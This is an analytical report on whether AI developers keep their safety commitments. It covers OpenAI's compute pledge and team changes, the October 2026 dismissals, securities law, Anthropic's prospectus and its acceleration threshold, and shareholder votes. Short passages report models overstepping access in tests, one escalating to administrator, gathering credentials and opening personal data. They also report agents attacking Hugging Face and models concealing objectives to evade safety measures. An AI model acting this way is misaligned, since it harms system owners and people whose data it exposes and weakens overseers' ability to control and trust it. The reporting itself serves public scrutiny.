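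*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPU time between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

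One source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year. Three readings of the promise then give very different results by May 2024, ten months into the four-year period.

| Reading | Units each year | Units due by May 2024 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | About 17 | 80 |
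| 5% every year | 5 | About 4 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2, 2, 2, then 14 | Just under 2 | 20 |

Tech Brew, summarising Farrow and Marantz's investigation, reports that the team received around 1–2% of computing power, on the oldest hardware. That is well short of 5% a year, and fits only a plan that left most of the computing power until the end. The comparison is rough, because the 1–2% may refer to OpenAI's total computing power at the time, which was probably growing. If the total had doubled since July 2023, the team would have received 2–4% of the original amount, still below 5%.

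In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned days later. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024) and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Altman's first response to Leike, a post quoted in The Blaze, was conciliatory: "he's right we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman then published a longer reply, in which they said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This is a reasonable research strategy, since experiments on real models can expose mistakes in a theory, but it doesn't answer the complaint about computing power. OpenAI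 didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Reassigning a safety team's members preserves the team's knowledge only if they stay at the company. Leike soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment research and left for Anthropic about three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left by that August, though he said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

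US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the pledge. It replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing power it had then secured to AI safety over several years. The original promise was for research on controlling superintelligence, whereas "AI safety" could include filters and tests for current products, so OpenAI could count work that the Superalignment team never did. This looks like a revision of the pledge, though OpenAI didn't present it as one.

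Kahn's sources were anonymous, which makes their account harder to check. Some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested equity if they publicly criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the paperwork. Leike said publicly that his team was "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' main claim.

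The sources disagree about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever lost his seat on the board and his influence inside the company. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, the promise depended heavily on one executive's standing. If the shortage began earlier, OpenAI probably never set aside the computing power it had announced. A charity fully controlled OpenAI throughout, but the team still didn't get the computing power.

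### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, soon after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

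The two accounts agree on most of the facts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), they disagree mainly over whether this arrangement counts as disbanding the team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, now studies self-improving AI.

The team's leadership had been unstable. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Another leader stepped down in April 2025. A specialist can learn a set of tests in a few months but may need longer to win enough trust to stop a launch.

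Earlier in July OpenAI had put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. The previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. In a memo quoted by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen said that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

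There is a good case for integrating safety specialists into engineering teams. Engineers can ignore a separate safety team until the week before a launch, when changes are hard to make. A specialist who works beside them can spot a dangerous ability earlier. Brockman defended the Preparedness changes on these grounds, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

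But the same executive may have to choose between a research deadline and a safety test. Splitting the work by subject could also leave gaps. A model that falls just below the danger thresholds for both biology and cyberattacks might pass two separate reviews, even if the combination of abilities is dangerous. Someone with the authority to object has to look at both sets of results.

OpenAI soon had to apply its framework without the old team. In August, it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level and paused some training. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Someone at OpenAI could therefore still slow a model's development. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so we can't tell whether the new arrangement worked or senior executives stepped in after an embarrassing attack.

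Staff outside safety were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left along with the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. One source called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, and much of the upheaval may have been unrelated to safety. Even so, a safety commitment could weaken if the people who understood it left.

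### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

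The researchers reject this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

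Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside investigator might still share something that company policy forbids, and a company might enforce that policy more strictly against people who have annoyed its executives. The messages to METR would help settle this, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated similar disclosures by staff outside safety. In an earlier confidentiality case, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, another safety researcher, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

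Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals affected work on its commitments. Balesni was coordinating work across companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and we don't know who took it over. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI started a limited version of this the following month, with METR among the participants, so someone was still working on that commitment.

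The letter also warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That would be serious at OpenAI, where part-time directors depend on staff to tell them when a safety process has failed. A survey of the remaining researchers by someone outside the company would be better evidence of this than either side's statement.

### What a count of dissolved teams can tell us

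Listed companies, a company fully controlled by a charity, and a public benefit corporation under a charity have all broken up safety teams in reorganisations, or may have done so. This counts against the idea that a mission-bound structure reliably protects such teams. The two OpenAI cases from 2024 are the strongest evidence against it, because the charity's legal control was strongest then.

But OpenAI's four entries in the table don't show that it is the least careful company, because it created more named safety teams than most developers and journalists follow its staff closely. Suppose every safety team had an independent 25% chance of being broken up in a given year. A company with four teams would have a 68% chance of losing at least one, compared with 25% for a company with one team and zero for a company with none. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a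 meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI had little to dissolve.

No comparable case at Anthropic is publicly known. This could be because its Long-Term Benefit Trust protected safety work, because its founders valued that work, or because the company was growing so fast that it had little reason to close teams. A fairer comparison would look at how often each developer breaks up safety teams and other teams of a similar size. If OpenAI reorganises its sales and product groups just as often, its safety teams may suffer more from general instability than from hostility to safety.

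### Telling integration from abandonment

A safety team's name on the organisation chart matters less than whether someone still has the responsibility, resources and authority to keep the safety commitment. The table shows how some practical signs of this apply to OpenAI's two most important cases.

| Sign | Superalignment after May 2024 | Preparedness after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A named person is responsible | Alignment research had a new leader, who left in August; nobody publicly took on the 20% pledge | Saachi Jain, with separate leaders for three areas |
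| That person can delay a launch | No such power known | Unclear; Jain reports to the head of research and safety |
| The staff and budget remain | Nearly half of AGI safety staff had gone by August | No job losses reported; budget unknown |
| The work continues | Shifted towards testing current models | OpenAI assessed Astra and paused some training |
| The company restates the promise or openly revises it | Restated in broader terms | OpenAI promised an update to its framework in August |

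Dissolving Superalignment looks like abandoning the specific pledge, even though other alignment research continued. The change to Preparedness looks closer to integration, but we need to see what happens when a dangerous result threatens an important launch and no public attack has put pressure on executives. The Next Web suggests checking whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. That is a useful test of openness, but a safety team could still lose its authority at a company that announces every pause its executives choose to make.

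A promise can also lack an obvious owner even when no team has been dissolved. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is still on OpenAI's website, and has asked the company to explain what it has done to prepare. Someone would have to decide when a rival was close enough, judge whether it was careful enough and work out how to transfer staff or computing power. If nobody has that job now, OpenAI would have to work these things out while still competing with the rival.

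The 20% pledge will be easier to check. Its four years end in July 2027. Because the amount is based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it becomes a smaller share of the company's total as that total grows. If the total had grown twentyfold, even the most demanding reading of the pledge would require only 1% of it each year. OpenAI could publish the original amount, how much computing power it has since used for work on controlling superintelligence, and which work it counted. Computing power provided late might satisfy the pledge's wording, but it would not make up for the delay to experiments the Superalignment researchers had to postpone in 2023 and 2024.

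## Securities filings and shareholder proposals

Investors in a publicly listed company can sue if it misleads them, and they can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have faced both for years, and Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, joined them in 2026. If either works, a stock market listing could help an AI developer keep its safety commitments, whatever its charter says about the public good.

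### When a safety statement becomes a legal risk

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about material facts, but it doesn't require them to keep their promises. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. The main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under it generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the misleading statement and that they lost money as a result. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares, so it applies to OpenAI even though its shares aren't publicly traded.

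A company that goes public faces a stricter rule under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a good reason to check a developer's claims about AI safety, even if they have no interest in the subject.

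Both rules concern what was true when the company made the statement. A developer that sincerely promises to pause and changes its mind two years later hasn't lied. An investor would have to show that the company never meant to pause, or that it kept describing the promise as its policy after dropping it. A claim that the company tested a particular model before release is much easier to disprove.

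Courts also dismiss claims about puffery, which is language so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. They claimed that its code of ethics and its statements about complying with the law had misled them. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against them because the statements were too generic. Courts would probably treat an AI company's statement that it takes safety extremely seriously the same way.

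Specific safety claims carry more legal risk than general ones. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Shareholders sued over the company's safety statements, including its published injury rates. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million. The settlement went to shareholders, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims.

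A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by making fewer statements that anyone can check. xAI's 2025 limit on how often a model could lie in a public test was checkable, but an investor's lawyer would struggle to show that Meta had broken its promise to publish reports "in a timely manner".

Companies also protect themselves with risk factors, the part of a filing that lists what could go wrong. Investors who have read that a model might get around its safeguards can't easily claim later that they weren't told. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet didn't disclose the flaw and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court in California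 let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, but did not disclose that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the company's appeal, then dismissed it without deciding the question. The appeals court covers San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

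The SEC has acted against false claims about AI, though the best-known cases concern exaggerated abilities. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about how much human help its drive-through ordering system needed. A case against a developer for violating its own safety framework would be harder, because the SEC would have to show that the violation mattered to investors.

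Securities law does little to protect people other than investors, mainly because liability depends on investors' losses. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a safety test and launching early. If there is a 10% chance that investors find out and win $5 billion, the expected cost is $500 million, so skipping the test would still be profitable. If the share price never falls, investors have no loss to sue over. Anyone harmed by the model would have to rely on a different law.

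### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk factors, about a third of the document, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It also warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

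Some of the warnings bear on whether outsiders can trust Anthropic's safety reports. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

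Anthropic described several of these risks as things that had already happened, an acknowledgement that Alphabet and Facebook left out. Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic had already published accounts of these incidents, but the listing put them in a document for which the company, its directors and its bankers are liable.

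The prospectus is less direct about how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety. Its cover says directors have a duty to balance profit against other interests, so shareholders would struggle to claim they weren't warned that a safety decision might cost them money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

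According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who bought shares on that basis could reasonably be unhappy if the company slowed this work for safety, though its charter entitles the board to do so.

A more basic objection is that a prospectus is written only for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. The State of AI, a website, points out that the rules on materiality and forward-looking statements rest on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. A warning about human extinction may be the most important sentence in the document, but a court would have no share price to use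 in calculating damages.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

One safety statement changed repeatedly during the listing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet it by having a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or by coming to "observe or expect" that its models are improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help. For the second, AI must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.

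| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic may "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15 |
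| November 9 | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's policy sensibly allows it to act on expectations, because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when the company built the models. By the time the scores show a doubling, research has been moving faster for months.

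The August report is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, but it also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

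The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, since 1.97 is below the threshold of two. But readers needed to know that Anthropic considered it plausible that it had exceeded the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the threshold, which make its conclusion harder to compare with earlier ones.

Despite its criticism, METR agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. METR didn't accuse the company of breaking its policy, so the episode counts as poor disclosure rather than a broken commitment.

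The measurements are also very uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the team settled on about twice as fast, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the same findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

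Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's explanation is plausible, and publishing methods for faster AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

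The timing suggests that the listing helped make Anthropic more candid. Between October 26 and November 2, the company replaced a warning about what might happen with an admission that it had happened, which is the correction that the Alphabet and Facebook rulings encourage. Eight days later, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of an important safety decision from a document about buying shares.

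METR's work is the main rival explanation for the change in wording. Its evaluators had access to Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, and Anthropic reviewed their findings for redactions before publication. Anthropic would have looked evasive if it had kept the old wording after METR published. The two pressures probably reinforced each other, because a shareholder's lawyer could use an outside report that contradicts a prospectus.

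Securities law was still an odd tool for this problem. Share buyers usually sue because they paid too much after the company made itself look better than it was. Many investors would consider faster research good news, so buyers may have no grounds to sue a company that understates it. They would have a stronger case if crossing the threshold brought expensive restrictions.

Anthropic currently has few binding safety commitments. It plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and models, and do more security research. Its policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Yang's Chinese report on the first amendment (2026), Anthropic also says it has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human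 oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. That statement is useful to investors, but Anthropic could adopt such a plan months later without the original statement having been false.

### How shareholder proposals work

Shareholders can also ask a listed company to change its conduct. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder with a small stake can put a proposal of up to 500 words in the material the company sends out before its annual meeting. Rules adopted in 2020 set the minimum stake at $2,000 of shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one. The board usually adds a recommendation to vote against the proposal.

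Most shareholder proposals are advisory, because state law leaves the management of a company to its directors. A board can ignore even a proposal that wins 90% of the vote. Ignoring it would be unwise at a company with no controlling shareholder, since the same investors can vote against the directors the following year. A founder with a majority of the votes can reelect the directors despite that opposition.

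Companies can leave some shareholder proposals out of their proxy statements, including those about ordinary business decisions. They traditionally asked the SEC's staff to confirm that it wouldn't object. Guidance from 2021 made it harder to exclude proposals on issues of broad social importance. The staff withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and went back to asking whether an issue was significant for the particular company. In November 2025, the staff said it would stop giving its view on most exclusions for the coming proxy season. That left companies to decide what to exclude, and shareholders who disagreed could sue.

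An AI developer would find it hard to argue that AI risk is insignificant to its business, but it could still argue that a proposal to delay models until they pass a certain test amounts to micromanagement. Requests for reports are easier to get onto the ballot, which is one reason most AI proposals take that form.

Fewer proposals now reach a vote. The number of environmental and social proposals that shareholders voted on fell by 47% between the 2025 and 2026 seasons, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). Average support for proposals of all kinds rose to 27.9%, as Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, also reports. The average could have risen because companies excluded unpopular proposals, even if investors didn't become more sympathetic. For example, if five proposals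 get 10% each and five get 40%, the average is 25%, but excluding two of the unpopular ones raises it to almost 29%.

### AI proposals at four companies

The table shows five of the main AI proposals that shareholders voted on in 2023 and 2024. The boards opposed all of them, and none passed. Support figures are rounded.

| Meeting | Request | Support | Later step by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
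| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on the risk of AI misinformation | 21% | Published a report on responsible AI in May 2024, as promised before the vote |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Set up a board committee on AI | 10% | Published a safety framework in February 2025, as promised at Seoul just before the vote |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on the risk of AI misinformation | 17% | Published a safety framework in February 2025, as promised at Seoul just before the vote |
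| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on the risk of AI misinformation | 18% | Updated the safety framework it had published before the vote |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% | No connected change is known |

Three of the companies published something about AI safety within a year of a vote, but they had already promised to, so the publications are weak evidence that the votes had an effect. The proposals concerned misinformation, training data and board committees. None included a request for a company to prove that it was following its safety framework, so we can infer little from the votes about how investors would respond to such a request.

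A shareholder proposal can succeed without passing, because the company may offer a change if the shareholder withdraws it. A table of votes leaves out withdrawn proposals, which may include the most successful ones. Records of those proposals and the letters about them would be a better guide to shareholders' influence.

More recent campaigns have shifted towards governments' use of AI and the cost of AI. In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion, supported by the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, were pressing Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). This request is closer to a safety question because it concerns whether Alphabet can detect misuse by powerful customers.

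SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists proposals for the 2027 season asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle what return they are getting on their AI spending. In the Amazon proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) says Amazon will spend around $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly AI infrastructure, and that it spent $42 billion more cash than it generated over the past year. SOC wants Amazon to publish the revenue it would need to match its historical returns. Shareholders are entitled to ask for this, but a public revenue target would give managers another reason to release models on schedule.

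### What a founder's votes do to the count

A proposal can get a low share of the total vote even when many outside shareholders support it. Suppose insiders hold 61% of the votes and all oppose a proposal that gets 17% overall. All of the support must have come from the other 39%, so about 44% of the outside votes (17 divided by 39) were in favour. The next table applies the same calculation to other blocs of votes.

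| Votes held by insiders who oppose | Outside support when a proposal gets 17% overall | Highest possible result if every outsider is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100% |
| 50.1%, as at Anthropic | 34% | 49.9% |
| 61% | 44% | 39% |
| 79%, as critics calculated for Musk at SpaceX | 81% | 21% |

These figures assume that everyone votes. Companies normally report support as a share of the votes cast, and small shareholders often don't vote. If the insiders with 61% all vote against a proposal but only four-fifths of the outside votes are cast, a result of 17% means that just over half of those outside votes were in favour. The same reported figure could therefore represent a minority or a majority of the outside votes cast, depending on turnout.

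Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. Outside shareholders can therefore pass a proposal only if the founders support it or disagree among themselves. Microsoft has no such bloc, so its 36% vote in December 2024 doesn't need adjusting for one, and a similar rise in support at the next vote would have been enough for a proposal to pass.

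Shareholder voting therefore puts the most pressure on Microsoft and the least on SpaceX, regardless of what either company has promised. Their records fit this pattern on one point: Microsoft kept its pledge to pause, while xAI dropped its numerical limits. But Microsoft's shareholders had never voted on that pledge.

Giving outside shareholders more votes wouldn't necessarily help safety either. Shareholders might use the votes to demand a slower release or the return on investment that SOC Investment Group is asking about. The founders' voting bloc at Anthropic protects the company from both demands.

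### Speed and vaguer promises

A stock market listing could also make a company less likely to keep its safety commitments. A company with public shareholders reports its results every quarter, and its staff can watch the value of their shares change every day. Managers who expect the share price to fall if they delay a release have a reason not to delay it.

Investors don't always reward speed, however. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its results for the third quarter of 2026. SOC Investment Group attributes the fall to capital spending almost $19 billion above analysts' estimates. Investors worried about spending might slow the building of data centres, and therefore the development of more powerful models. They might equally press the company to earn more from its existing models, which would not improve testing. Less than two weeks after listing, Anthropic decided to delay its next training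 run, which shows that a newly public company can still slow down, at least when its founders control the vote.

The greater danger may be that lawyers take the detail out of safety commitments. Under the puffery rule, a company takes on more legal risk by promising to keep a model's error rate below 5% than by promising to be responsible. Outsiders can tell when the company breaks the specific promise, which is why the public would prefer it and the company's lawyers would prefer the vague one.

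xAI's history fits this worry best. It removed its two numerical limits in June 2026, the month SpaceX listed, though European rules may also have influenced the new wording. Lawyers preparing for the listing may have asked for the change, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

Anthropic's largest retreat came well before it had public shareholders. In February 2026 it replaced its promise to pause with goals that, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, it publishes and grades itself against. A company can miss a goal without breaking a promise, so this wording also carries less legal risk. Google and Meta, which were publicly listed throughout, also softened their pledges with vaguer wording, as did OpenAI, which has never been listed. Competition or new laws, rather than a stock market listing, could explain all of these changes.

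Anthropic's next few policies will be a better test because we can compare them with detailed versions from before the listing. The most useful measure would be the number of sentences in each version that an outsider could prove false. If that number falls while Anthropic's testing and security stay the same, legal caution would be a more likely reason than a change of mind about safety.
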